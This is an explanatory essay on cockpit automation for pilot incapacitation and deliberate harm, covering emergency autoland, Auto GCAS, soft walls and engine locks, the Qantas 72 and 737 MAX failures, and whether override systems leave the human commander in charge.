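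It may be a long time before the system performs a true rescue. If each aircraft flies 150 hours a year, as Joe Casey assumes, 2,500 aircraft fly 375,000 hours a year, and the British rate would produce one collapse about every nine years. Private owners may be older and less healthy than airline pilots, but even ten times that rate would produce only about one collapse a year. Garmin called the Colorado flight the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", which does not rule out activations that pilots cancelled. A count of those would show how often the system starts to take over from a fit pilot.

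Joe Casey's better argument is that loss of control and collisions should take priority because they threaten King Air pilots far more often than illness does. But passengers on a single-pilot aircraft have few alternatives to automation if the pilot cannot fly. According to AIN's *NTSB* (2026), a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A in 2024 after its pilot died of cardiac arrest, but most passengers could not do this.

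### Descending when the cabin loses pressure

On the Colorado flight, a simpler function, which Garmin calls emergency descent mode, activated first. Low cabin pressure triggers it, so it doesn't have to assess the pilot. By default, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees left, off its airway and away from traffic below, and descends to 15,000 feet. If the pilot does not intervene, autoland follows.

The air is still thin at 15,000 feet, but people who passed out higher up have a good chance of recovering there. That altitude is also above every US mountain outside Alaska, though not above the top of Mont Blanc. According to the British notice, manufacturers can programme a different altitude or turn.

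Some airliners have a similar function. On the Airbus A350, if the pilots do not react to an excessive cabin altitude warning within a short countdown, the aircraft automatically starts an emergency descent and levels off at a lower altitude. It does not then choose an airport and land. The aim is to give the pilots air in which they can regain consciousness, on the assumption that at least one will.

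This kind of descent might have saved the Helios flight, which stayed near 34,000 feet for about two hours. It would not help a crew disabled by fatigue, or by fumes that remain in the cockpit on the way down. The trigger is more reliable than any sensor on a pilot's body, but a faulty pressure reading could still send a healthy crew down through other traffic, so the countdown matters.

### Avoiding other aircraft

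Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) that exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. If the gap will be too small, it issues an order to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends.

On most airliners the pilots have to carry out the collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend. Its designers assume that they will start within about five seconds, which an incapacitated crew would not do. Airbus introduced a version of the system, first on the A380, in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre while the pilots monitor it. The pilots can disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

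This automation only guards against collisions with other aircraft. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, it can only make its own aircraft climb or descend, and it doesn't command either within about 1,000 feet of the ground. It also needs the autopilot to be engaged.

Garmin's autoland does not respond to collision-avoidance orders. The British notice warns that the equipment on the other aircraft may therefore reverse its order partway through the manoeuvre. That crew has to follow the reversal promptly, because theirs is the only aircraft taking avoiding action. Mismatched responses contributed to a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, that killed 71 people, after one crew followed its collision-avoidance order and the other followed a controller's contrary instruction.

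### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Fighter pilots, unlike airline pilots, can pass out in a hard turn as blood drains from the head, and they may stay unconscious long enough to hit the ground. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese F-16 fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 feet in December 2025 after its pilot blacked out. He woke after another pilot in the formation radioed him repeatedly, and landed safely.

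The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is for cases when nobody wakes the pilot in time. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and the US Air Force has used it since 2014. It compares the aircraft's position and movement with a digital map of the terrain, and continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g). When that path would only just clear the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre.

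A simplified calculation shows what it has to work out. If speed stays constant, the height an upright aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is:

height lost = (v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the angle of the dive and n is the strength of the pull as a multiple of g. At 250 metres per second, in a 45-degree dive with a 5 g pull, the aircraft loses about 450 metres. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses about another 180 metres. The manoeuvre must begin about 630 metres above the ground, roughly three and a half seconds before the aircraft would hit it. A real system also needs a margin for errors in the map and for the time the pull takes to build up.

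Fighter pilots dive at targets and fly low on purpose, so a system that acted even a few seconds earlier could interrupt them. In this example, a system that acted three seconds earlier would intervene at about 1,160 metres, and would take over from a fit pilot who had planned to pull out at 900 metres. Pilots would soon learn to distrust it or turn it off, as some ships' officers do with the watch alarm. The developers therefore put avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, and set the system to act so late that an alert pilot would already have started to pull up.

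Waiting until the last moment also gives the system better evidence that the pilot needs help. A fit pilot pulls up, which changes the predicted path, so the system never has to act. If no recovery is under way by the last moment, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or unaware of the ground. The same manoeuvre works in all three cases, so the system does not need a diagnosis and avoids most of the false-alarm problem of medical sensors.

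Pilots can override the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick. Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* explains that the pilot can resume flying by hand once the aircraft is safe. The system takes over for only seconds and doesn't choose a destination or land, so a pilot who stays unconscious is still at risk.

In the latest published count, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary credits the ground-collision avoidance system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The manufacturer has an interest in a high figure, and counting a save always means judging what would have happened without the system. That judgement is fairly easy here because the system acts only when an aircraft is seconds from the ground. This count is much stronger evidence than one landing in Colorado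 with two fit pilots on board.

The United States has since extended the system to the F-35A, seven years earlier than planned, according to Fliegerweb. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Older aircraft are harder to convert. Taiwan's F-16s began with analogue flight controls, which engineers had to adapt before a computer could fly the manoeuvre. In January 2026 Taiwan's defence minister hoped to finish the upgrade by the end of 2027, according to NOWnews. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that by May the air force was promising to finish before the end of 2028.

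A Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea that January, which increased pressure to install the system. But the air force said that a computer failure might have caused the crash, and a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't work if that computer fails. Auto GCAS therefore might not have prevented the accident.

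An airliner could not simply copy this design. Its ground-proximity equipment warns the pilots but normally leaves the recovery to them. An airliner also can't pull 5 g or climb as steeply, so it would have to start its recovery much earlier. To climb 1,000 metres over a ridge at a gradient of one in ten, it needs 10 kilometres, or nearly a minute at 180 metres per second. A fit crew might be planning to make an ordinary turn during that minute, so their not climbing would be much weaker evidence that something was wrong.

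### DragonFly and the gap for large airliners

Airbus has tested parts of an emergency autoland for airliners. In January 2023 it announced that its subsidiary Airbus UpNext, which builds experimental technology, was running trials on an A350-1000 test aircraft in a project called DragonFly. The trials covered automatic diversion from cruise, automatic landing and help with taxiing. In a simulated incapacitation, the aircraft calculated a new route that accounted for terrain, weather and restricted airspace, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. During taxi tests at Toulouse, the equipment gave audio alerts about obstacles and helped control speed.

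Test pilots were on board throughout the DragonFly tests, and Airbus presented the technology as assistance for crews. Its announcement described what the aircraft could do but gave no figures for how often it succeeded or how it coped with broken equipment. DragonFly shows that a large airliner can perform these tasks, but not that passengers could depend on it with nobody at the controls.

Airliners already land automatically in fog, using several autopilots so that the landing can continue after a single failure near the ground. But they do this at airports with suitable equipment, and with pilots who configure the aircraft and can take over. Earlier in the flight, an autopilot that loses reliable data, such as airspeed, may disconnect and leave the flying to the crew. If no pilot were able to fly, that would probably be fatal. To land without a pilot, an airliner would need an autopilot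 that kept working after such failures from cruise to the end of the landing roll.

At DeJohn and colleagues' rate, unrelated illnesses would disable both pilots in the same hour only about once in 20 trillion flight hours. A shared cause, such as smoke or lost cabin pressure, is more likely to disable both, and it can come with damage to the aircraft. The automation is therefore most likely to be needed when it is also likely to be damaged.

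After an engine fire warning, pilots must identify the correct engine, shut it down and discharge its extinguishers. Smoke in the cabin is harder to deal with, because the crew may need to find the source, switch off electrical equipment and decide how far they can safely fly. Switching off the wrong circuit could disable the system that is flying the aircraft. An automated system that always chose the nearest suitable runway would save time, but it would also have to determine whether an aircraft with damaged brakes could stop there.

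Airports would need to change as well. Garmin's system is unlikely to select an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year, which keeps small aircraft away from the busiest runways. A large airliner may have to use a busy airport, because it needs a long, strong runway and a rescue service big enough for hundreds of people. It might also have to cross borders or busy airspace to get there, while controllers move other aircraft out of its way.

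The British regulator has asked controllers and airport rescue crews to prepare for Garmin's system, and tells them to assume a medical emergency on board. For an airliner, they would need more information, including whether the pilots were alive, whether there was a fire, and whether the aircraft could break off its approach. After the aircraft stopped, the cabin crew would have to decide whether to evacuate, and would need to know that the engines were off before opening the doors.

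## Should an aircraft refuse a conscious pilot's command?

A pilot can switch off Garmin's emergency autoland with one button, even if that pilot is impaired. This suits a system designed for pilots who fall ill, because a pilot who reaches for the button is usually fit to fly. But a pilot who means harm, or one who is awake but badly confused, can also switch it off. To stop them, the aircraft's computers would have to refuse a command from someone at the controls.

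Some airliners already refuse certain commands, and engineers have proposed going much further. Each proposal depends on what the computers can recognise, how quickly they can act, and what happens to a fit crew when the computers are wrong.

### Limits on speed, angle and load

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore alter a command before carrying it out. Designers use this to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely.

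Airbus sets hard limits that apply when all systems are working. On an A320, pulling the sidestick fully back gives about as much lift as the wing can produce without stalling, and the pilot can't bank beyond 67 degrees or put more than 2.5 g on the airframe. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, make the controls heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls or pushes hard enough can go past it. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) describes similar designs for cars and drones, in which a person and the automation push on the same wheel or stick and the person can override the automation by pushing harder.

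Hard limits help most when a pilot has no attention to spare. In January 2009 an A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. The aircraft's limits let the captain hold the stick fully back just above the water without stalling, and all 155 people on board survived. The argument for Boeing's approach, which lets pilots override such limits, is that a pilot may prefer overstressing the aircraft to hitting a mountain, and that a pilot who can see that a sensor is wrong should be able to overrule it.

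Envelope limits are the easiest kind of refusal to build because they work continuously and need only measurements of the aircraft's own motion. However, they are nearly useless against deliberate harm. No envelope limit would have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot's descent, because it was an ordinary manoeuvre in the wrong place.

### Soft walls

A system that stopped such a descent would need a map. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one he called "soft walls". Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* (2001) explains that the aircraft would carry a three-dimensional map of forbidden airspace and compare it with its position, determined by satellite navigation and its own gyroscopes. A pilot who came close to a boundary would feel the aircraft pushing away, as if in turbulence. If the pilot banked left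 towards a forbidden zone, the system would counter by banking right, according to SpaceDaily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay*. The push would grow until the pilot could not enter the zone.

Lee wanted no override, either on board or from the ground. "It doesn't work if there is an off switch," he told Salon. *Soft Walls. or Who's flying the airplane?*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes the project's reply to pilots that restricted control is better than being shot down, and that forced landings and control from the ground would leave them with less authority than Soft Walls would.

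A soft wall has to start pushing early enough for the aircraft to turn. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary needs a distance at least equal to its turning radius:

R = V² / (g tan φ)

Here V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. An airliner banked at 30 degrees has a turning radius of about 3 kilometres at 130 metres per second (250 knots), and about 11 kilometres at a cruising speed of 250 metres per second. The Pentagon is less than 3 kilometres from the middle of Washington's Reagan National airport, so an aircraft gathering speed just after take-off there would have little room to turn away.

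Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a modern version of the idea on a modified F-16. Their system repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a preset safe manoeuvre, such as a level turn away from the boundary. It then mixes the pilot's command with that manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe manoeuvre

λ is 0 far from any limit, and the pilot flies normally. It rises towards 1 as the margin shrinks, and at 1 the pilot's command has no effect. The Air Force's ground-collision system, by contrast, does not intervene until the last moment and then takes over completely.

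The F-16 flew 14 test scenarios on five flights in September 2024, and in some the pilot tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to climb above a 22,700-foot ceiling and then descend below an 18,700-foot floor. The system held both limits, and λ never reached 1. In another, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards a forbidden area with λ close to 1, and the aircraft kept flying along the boundary. In a later test, the pilot regained control when turning away from the boundary.

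The load on the aircraft sometimes passed its limit by a fraction of a g, because the real aircraft responded differently from the simplified model in the software. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantees are only as good as that model. The pilot could take back control, and did so to end one test, so the flights did not evaluate Lee's rule against overrides. An airliner could not turn like this F-16, which banked to 75 degrees at one boundary, because a level turn at that angle puts almost 4 g on the aircraft.

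Pilots objected to soft walls from the start. One airline pilot told Salon that he could accept an aircraft that prevented stalls, but "not one that takes navigation into its own hands". Lee himself pointed out that avoiding a zone might require more power from an engine that was on fire. He also recognised that an attacker might interfere with satellite navigation, so the aircraft would need enough backups to keep the software from disabling it.

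Drawing the zones would also be difficult. Lee argued that no emergency could justify landing on Fifth Avenue, which is hard to dispute. But a zone around Manhattan with a few kilometres of margin would also cover the Hudson, which was the right place for US Airways Flight 1549 to land in 2009 after it lost thrust in both engines. A wall that followed the terrain, to protect against crashes like Germanwings, would have the same problem everywhere, since any field might be the best place to land an aircraft without engine power.

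### Autopilots that nobody on board can switch off

Boeing applied to patent a more drastic system in 2003. As summarised in the European Patent Office's *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel* (2005), automatic control would engage when someone threatened the security of the onboard controls. It could engage by itself, or a person could engage it from on board or by radio. Neither pilots nor hijackers could then regain control, and the aircraft would fly to a designated airfield and land.

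The system would have to recognise an attack on the cockpit, which no simple measurement can do. A crew facing hijackers could press a button within seconds, but a pilot who meant harm would not. Automatic engagement would therefore need a sensor that detects intent, and none exists. If the system engaged by mistake, a fit crew would lose control of the aircraft for the rest of the flight. The King Air crew in Colorado were ready to disconnect their system if it malfunctioned, but this crew could not.

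An autopilot without an off switch would also have to keep flying through faults that make today's autopilots disengage, because no pilot could take over. Eraslan and colleagues explain that current autopilots disengage when they become ineffective, which can return control to the pilot at the worst possible moment.

In simulations by Eraslan and colleagues, the autopilot performed better with a pilot's help. The pilot monitored how much capacity the control surfaces had left and, after a failure, gave the autopilot two estimates that it used to adjust its behaviour. The evidence is thin because the subjects were one airline pilot and several students, but it suggests that locking out a fit pilot can make the automation perform worse.

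### Control from the ground

The third option is to let someone on the ground fly the aircraft. Two weeks after the 2001 attacks, President Bush promised to look into technology that would let controllers land a distressed aircraft remotely. The US Air Force already flew Predator drones from thousands of miles away, but aviation experts widely rejected the idea for airliners, according to Salon. They doubted that a link could send everything about the aircraft's condition to the ground and carry commands back in real time.

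Researchers have since returned to the idea for airliners with one pilot. *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews designs in which an operator on the ground takes over some of the co-pilot's work. If the pilot collapses, the operator assumes the captain's role and the systems on board carry out the operator's commands, so the airliner in effect becomes a large drone. One operator may be able to support several aircraft on normal flights, but research it cites suggests that an operator helping an aircraft in trouble should do nothing else.

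Remote control from the ground is easiest to justify when the pilot is unconscious, because nobody on board is competing for control. To take over from a conscious pilot, an operator on the ground would have to disable the cockpit controls, which combines the risks of remote control with those of an autopilot that has no off switch. The operator would also have to judge from a distance whether a silent crew was hostile, ill or dealing with smoke in the cockpit, which controllers could not do on the Germanwings flight.

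Xu and colleagues say that nobody has settled who would have the final authority. In today's cockpits, the captain keeps control until he or she hands it to someone else, but this rule doesn't cover a captain who refuses to do so. They also ask whether authority should pass automatically to the ground when a pilot becomes unfit, how the operator would learn of it, and whether a backup operator would be needed in case the pilots in the air and on the ground both meant harm.

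A remote link also gives attackers a new target. SpaceDaily reports Lee's warning that someone could jam the link, break into it, or seize a control centre and hijack aircraft from the ground. Encryption would make a break-in harder, but it can't stop jamming or an authorised operator who turns hostile. Such an operator might also have access to many aircraft, not just one as a hostile pilot does. A link that only let the ground suggest diversions would be safer, but a hostile pilot could decline them.

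### Locks on engine controls

A pilot can stop an engine at any time by cutting off its fuel. A lock would prevent this in some phases of flight, such as the first minute after take-off.

Airliners already have one lock of this kind. It keeps pilots from using reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft after landing, until the wheels are on the ground. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in wind and rain, and one of its main wheels touched down well before the other. The computers still treated the aircraft as airborne, so the pilots could not use reverse thrust for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The lock had to detect only whether the aircraft had landed, and it failed to do so promptly when the crew urgently needed to slow down.

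A lock on fuel would have to recognise more situations. Pilots shut down engines that are on fire or badly damaged, and they must be able to stop both before passengers evacuate on the ground. They also cut the fuel to restart an engine. When a Boeing airliner loses thrust on both engines, the drill is to move both fuel switches to "cutoff" and then back to "run". *Air India 787 Crash Preliminary Report Wrong*, a law firm's blog post, bases its theory of the Air India 171 crash on this drill. The theory is partisan and unproven, but the drill is a real objection to a lock, because cutting the fuel may be the right response when both engines have failed.

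The reply is that the computers could tell the two situations apart by checking engine thrust. If both engines are producing normal thrust, a crew has little reason to cut the fuel seconds after take-off. If thrust has already been lost, the lock could release to allow a restart. This depends on accurate thrust readings, because a false "normal" reading would block a restart when the crew had no time to correct it.

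### When the computers had false data

In two well-known cases, automation acted on bad data against the pilots' wishes. The first was on 7 October 2008, when Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), one of the three units that supply flight data began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain flew by hand. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down because false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling.

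The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds and dropped 150 feet. It lost 690 feet in total, and the movement threw people against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the aircraft dived again, less violently, and the stick again had no effect for at least two seconds. The captain could recover from each dive but couldn't prevent it or override it as it began. He declared an emergency and diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia.

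Airbus had designed the computers to handle faulty sensors. They compared three readings, and if one of the two they relied on strayed, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. They could not handle false spikes that came 1.2 seconds apart, a flaw that design reviews, simulations and tests had all missed. The ATSB knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, and thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. Airbus redesigned the software.

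False sensor readings led to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The readings triggered MCAS, a function that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the main wing seemed close to a stall. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Lion Air flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about 6 minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019.

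The MAX pilots had more ways to override the automation than the Qantas captain, but they had to find the right one while the aircraft kept diving:

- **Pulling back on the control column** did not stop MCAS, although on earlier 737s it would interrupt an unwanted nose-down movement of the stabiliser.
- **The trim switches on the column** stopped it, but while the false reading lasted it started again about five seconds after the pilots released them.
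- **Cutting power to the stabiliser's motor** stopped it for good, but left the pilots to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut power to the stabiliser trim motor and reached their destination. The crew of flight 610 did not cut the power, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but at their speed they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once per event and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

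The Qantas figure gives a rough idea of how reliable a block would have to be. If every airliner had a block that acted wrongly once in 28 million flight hours, and the world's airlines flew 70 million hours a year, there would be two or three false interventions a year. The BEA's list of crashes that a crew member may have caused deliberately includes seven fatal ones in about 35 years, or one every five years, so there would be about 12 false interventions for each such crash. Even if the block prevented all of these crashes, it would reduce the total number of crashes only if fewer than about one in 12 false interventions caused one.

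Qantas 72 would pass that test. The original MCAS would not, because two of the three flights on which it is known to have acted on false data crashed. The estimate is crude because it bases a rate on one event and the BEA's list includes doubtful cases. It also covers only one of the ways such a system can fail.

### The first seconds after take-off

Just after take-off, there is almost no time to detect or correct a dangerous command. If a pilot cut the fuel to both engines 100 metres above the ground, an airliner with its wheels and flaps out might glide 10 metres forward for each metre it lost. At 80 metres per second, it would reach the ground in about 12 seconds, or perhaps a few seconds later if it was still climbing. A jet engine usually needs tens of seconds to relight and return to full thrust.

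Of the proposals, only a lock could prevent this crash, because it would act before the fuel stopped. Someone on the ground would barely have noticed the problem. A soft wall only keeps aircraft away from protected places, and an autopilot can't fly far without thrust. Envelope limits would keep the aircraft from stalling on the way down, which might make the impact more survivable.

When one engine fails or catches fire after take-off, airlines generally teach crews to fly the aircraft first and shut the engine down only after reaching a safe height, commonly at least 400 feet. A lock that prevented shutdown only below that height, and only for an engine running normally, would rarely interfere with a crew following this procedure.

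Refusing a steering command is much harder to justify. Pushing the nose down near the ground can be an attack, as it would have appeared to be on Japan Air Lines 350, but a pilot who loses thrust after take-off has to lower the nose at once to keep flying speed. The control movement is the same in both cases, and the system would have a second or two to distinguish them.

*System for Incapacitation Detection Based on Pilot Perception* (2026), a patent application, describes a system for detecting one specific mistake. When an aircraft accelerates, the force pressing the pilot into the seat feels like a climb. In level flight, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared feels like a climb of about 11.5 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 2/9.8). A pilot who can't see outside may push the nose down to correct this false climb. The system would calculate the pitch that the pilot probably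 feels. If the pilot's inputs matched that pitch instead of the real one, the system could warn the crew or take control.

The application points out that simpler schemes, which remove a pilot's authority when an input strays too far from what the computer expects, don't allow for emergencies that call for abrupt movements, such as avoiding birds or abandoning a landing. Looking for a known error is better than treating every unusual input as suspect. But the application includes no test results, and the inputs of a pilot who lowers the nose after losing an engine might still match the pattern of that error.

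### Refusing, delaying or asking

The computers could respond to a suspicious command by blocking it, carrying it out after a delay, waiting for a second person to confirm it, or carrying it out and alerting the other pilot. The table compares these responses when a pilot tries to cut the fuel to a healthy engine.

| Response | If the pilot means harm | If the pilot is right | Just after take-off |
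|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Prevents the shutdown | The crew can't stop an engine they need to stop | Acts in time |
| Ten-second delay with a warning | A colleague can cancel it | The engine runs ten seconds longer | Works if the colleague reacts |
| Second person confirms | Prevents it unless the colleague agrees by mistake | Fails if the colleague is ill or absent | Acts in time |
| Alert to the other pilot | The colleague can only try to restart the engine | Costs a moment's distraction | Too late |

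The table understates one advantage of the delay. If a sensor is faulty, a block may reject the crew's commands for the rest of the flight, whereas a delay would hold them up for ten seconds. That could still be serious for a crew trying to restart both engines, so the delay should not apply to an engine that has already lost thrust.

Requiring confirmation would enforce what crews already do, since one pilot normally checks with the other before shutting down an engine. It would also catch honest mistakes, which may be the more common danger. In 1989 two fit pilots shut down the wrong engine of a Boeing 737, and a message that the engine was running normally might have made them look again. A lone pilot has nobody to confirm a command, so the system would eventually have to accept it, and the requirement would only delay it.

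If an aircraft refuses one command, the pilot can try another. The off-duty pilot on Horizon Air 2059 reached for the emergency shutdown handles, which crews need in an engine fire, so locking them would make a real fire more dangerous. Regulators faced a similar trade-off with the manual lock on the cockpit door. EASA's task force estimated that crews use it on only about one flight in 250,000 and recognised that a pilot could misuse it, but kept the lock because it found no suitable alternative for when the electronic one fails.

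The Germanwings flight shows how much these choices depend on who else is in the cockpit. An alert in the cabin or a delay would only have given the captain more time outside a locked door. The autopilot could have refused to descend below the height of the mountains without a second person's confirmation. This would have hindered a fit crew very little, since they could still have descended by hand, but the co-pilot could have done the same.

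## Can automated monitoring intervene and leave humans in command?

A system that refuses a pilot's commands could be perfectly reliable and still be unacceptable, if it left nobody on board in charge. A short argument concludes that it would:

1. Commanding an aircraft means having the last word on what it does.
2. A system that acts without the commander's consent takes away the last word.
3. So no human is in command of an aircraft while such a system can act.

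If this is right, it rules out much more than locks on engine controls. It also rules out Garmin's emergency autoland starting without the pilot's consent after a long period with no response.

### What the last word requires

International rules give the commander final authority over the aircraft, but no airline captain can decide everything. An A320 captain can't bank beyond 67 degrees when all the systems are working, and an American dispatcher can cancel or redirect the flight. People still regard the captain as in command because the captain decides where to go, whether to continue and when to land. A system reduces that command to the extent that it takes over such decisions, so an autoland that chooses the airport reduces it far more than a bank limit does.

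The argument also overlooks that a commander can consent in advance. An autopilot moves the control surfaces without approval each time, and nobody objects, since a pilot engaged it. A captain could likewise agree before departure that the aircraft should fly itself if he collapses. That agreement means little if he can't refuse, but if captains can switch the system off, some will. If a captain agreed before departure but presses the cancel button when the system intervenes, the later decision should count.

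A system that acts first and lets the pilot stop it leaves final authority with the pilot, at least in principle. In practice, the pilot has to know that the system is acting, know how to stop it, and have time to do so. The Air Force's ground-collision system meets these conditions fairly well, with a switch on the control stick to stop it and a manoeuvre that lasts seconds. The first version of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX did not meet them, because the pilots' manual did not mention the system.

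The best reply to the argument is that an unconscious commander exercises no authority, so a system that lands the aircraft takes none from him. This is true as far as it goes, but software can detect that a commander has not responded without being able to tell whether he is still exercising authority. The King Air pilots in Colorado chose not to respond. Also, when a captain faints, authority passes to the next person in the order of succession, who may be asleep a few metres away. A system that diverted the aircraft without waking the first officer would be taking the first officer's authority.

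The reply therefore justifies a system that acts while no fit person is available, tries to find one, and stops when one objects, but not a system that overrides a fit commander's objection.

### Four things a monitor can do

Much of the dispute comes from treating all automated monitoring as one thing. A monitor can inform the pilot, alert another person, act when nobody answers, or override a pilot who does answer. The table compares these four actions, and its last column shows who ought to be responsible in each case, though a court would not always agree.

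| What the system does | What triggers it | Who can cancel it | Harm if it is wrong | Who should be accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs the pilot | Signs of drowsiness, or a long silence | The pilot | A moment's distraction | The pilot |
| Alerts another person | An unanswered prompt, or repeated warnings | The pilot, until the call goes out | Lost sleep, embarrassment, less privacy | The person called, for what he or she does next |
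| Acts when nobody answers | Silence after several prompts | Any pilot, at any time | Almost none if it holds course, much more if it lands | The manufacturer and the airline, until a pilot takes over |
| Acts against a pilot who answers | A dangerous command or flight path | Nobody, or two people together | Possibly a crash | The manufacturer, and the regulator that approved it |

Automation that only informs the pilot leaves the pilot in command, but its advice can become the decision in practice when the pilot has nothing to compare it with. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition run by the European regulator, which helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Two alert pilots can question such a tool's suggestions, but a pilot who woke three minutes ago may simply accept the airport at the top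 of its list.

Alerting another person doesn't move the controls either, but it changes the relationship between the people on board. A first officer who gets an alarm about the captain has a reason to question him that doesn't depend on courage, which would have helped some of the junior pilots in Besco's and Pope's accounts. Whoever gets the alarm has to judge it, because it may be wrong. A captain may accept an alarm that goes to his first officer but object strongly to one that goes to his employer.

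A monitoring system can call a colleague on weak evidence because a false call does little harm. An impaired pilot can still press a button, so the system should wake the colleague after three drowsiness warnings in half an hour, even if the pilot has answered all three.

If a system acts because nobody answers, and the pilot turns out to be fit, the harm depends almost entirely on what the system does. Staying on the cleared route does almost no harm, but diverting or landing can do a lot. The system should therefore wait longer before taking steps that are harder to undo.

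Automation that overrides a responsive pilot takes away the final authority that the argument is about. Hard envelope limits already do this, within a narrow range that the manufacturer publishes and pilots train with. Outside that range, overriding the pilot also undermines accountability. If a captain tries to turn away from a mountain and the software blocks the turn, nobody can fairly hold him responsible for the crash.

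A commander does remain accountable for whether the monitor is on, as the captain of the NCL Salten found in court.

### A pilot alone in cruise stops responding

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 250 metres per second with the autopilot on. The captain is alone at the controls, and the first officer is asleep in a compartment next to the cockpit. Before the first officer left, the two pilots agreed on which airports to use in an emergency, as Zon and Roelen recommend. The captain then loses consciousness.

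The times below are invented, but they put the call to the first officer inside the study's 90-second benchmark for noticing an incapacitated colleague.

| Time since the collapse | What the system does | How a fit pilot regains control |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | A camera has registered closed eyes, and a message requests a response | One press ends the sequence, and nobody else hears of it |
| 45 s | A loud alarm sounds in the cockpit | The same |
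| 1 min | Alarms sound in the rest compartment and at the cabin crew's station | One press restores control, but the first officer still comes to check |
| 2 min | Controllers and the airline receive a message that no pilot is responding | The same, and the pilot tells the ground that he is fit |
| 4 min | The first officer sits down and confirms that he has taken over | The first officer has control, and a captain who wakes must ask him for it |
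| 15 min, if neither pilot has responded | The aircraft turns towards the agreed airport | One press by either pilot |
| About 1 hour | The aircraft lands and stops | One press by either pilot, until touchdown |

For the first minute the system only makes noise. A fit captain who had shut his eyes against the sun presses the button and carries on. Privacy matters here because most prompts will go to fit pilots, who would hate a system that reported every prompt to the airline.

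After one minute, the captain can still take back control of the aircraft by pressing the button, but doing so no longer stops the first officer from coming. Pressing a button is little evidence that the captain is unimpaired, and the first officer can check by looking at him, asking which airport they are heading for, and listening to the answer.

The unconscious captain may also slump onto the controls, with nobody there for several minutes to pull him off. The system could ignore pressure on the stick from the one-minute mark until someone presses the button. For a fit pilot, the stick would be unresponsive for perhaps a second, so this step needs more careful testing than any of the alarms.

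A press should restore the pilot's authority and leave the autopilot engaged in its previous mode, so that he doesn't suddenly have to fly by hand. He should also be able to take back only the radio, which the King Air pilots could not do.

The danger continues after the first officer arrives at four minutes, because he may still be groggy 500 kilometres later. Under European guidance on the short naps that pilots may already take in their seats, a pilot stays away from the controls for 20 minutes after waking. The other pilot is awake on those flights, but in this example the first officer is the only pilot available.

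Pilots would probably not follow a rule that a commander who has just woken must wait out a recovery period in an emergency. Most pilots in one of the project's simulator experiments had difficulty keeping to a fixed recovery period, and several called it artificial. They thought it especially unrealistic when the commander had been the one resting. In the project's other simulator experiment, crews dealt with an engine fire as well as usual when one pilot had been awake for less than three minutes, but the other pilot in those crews was fit.

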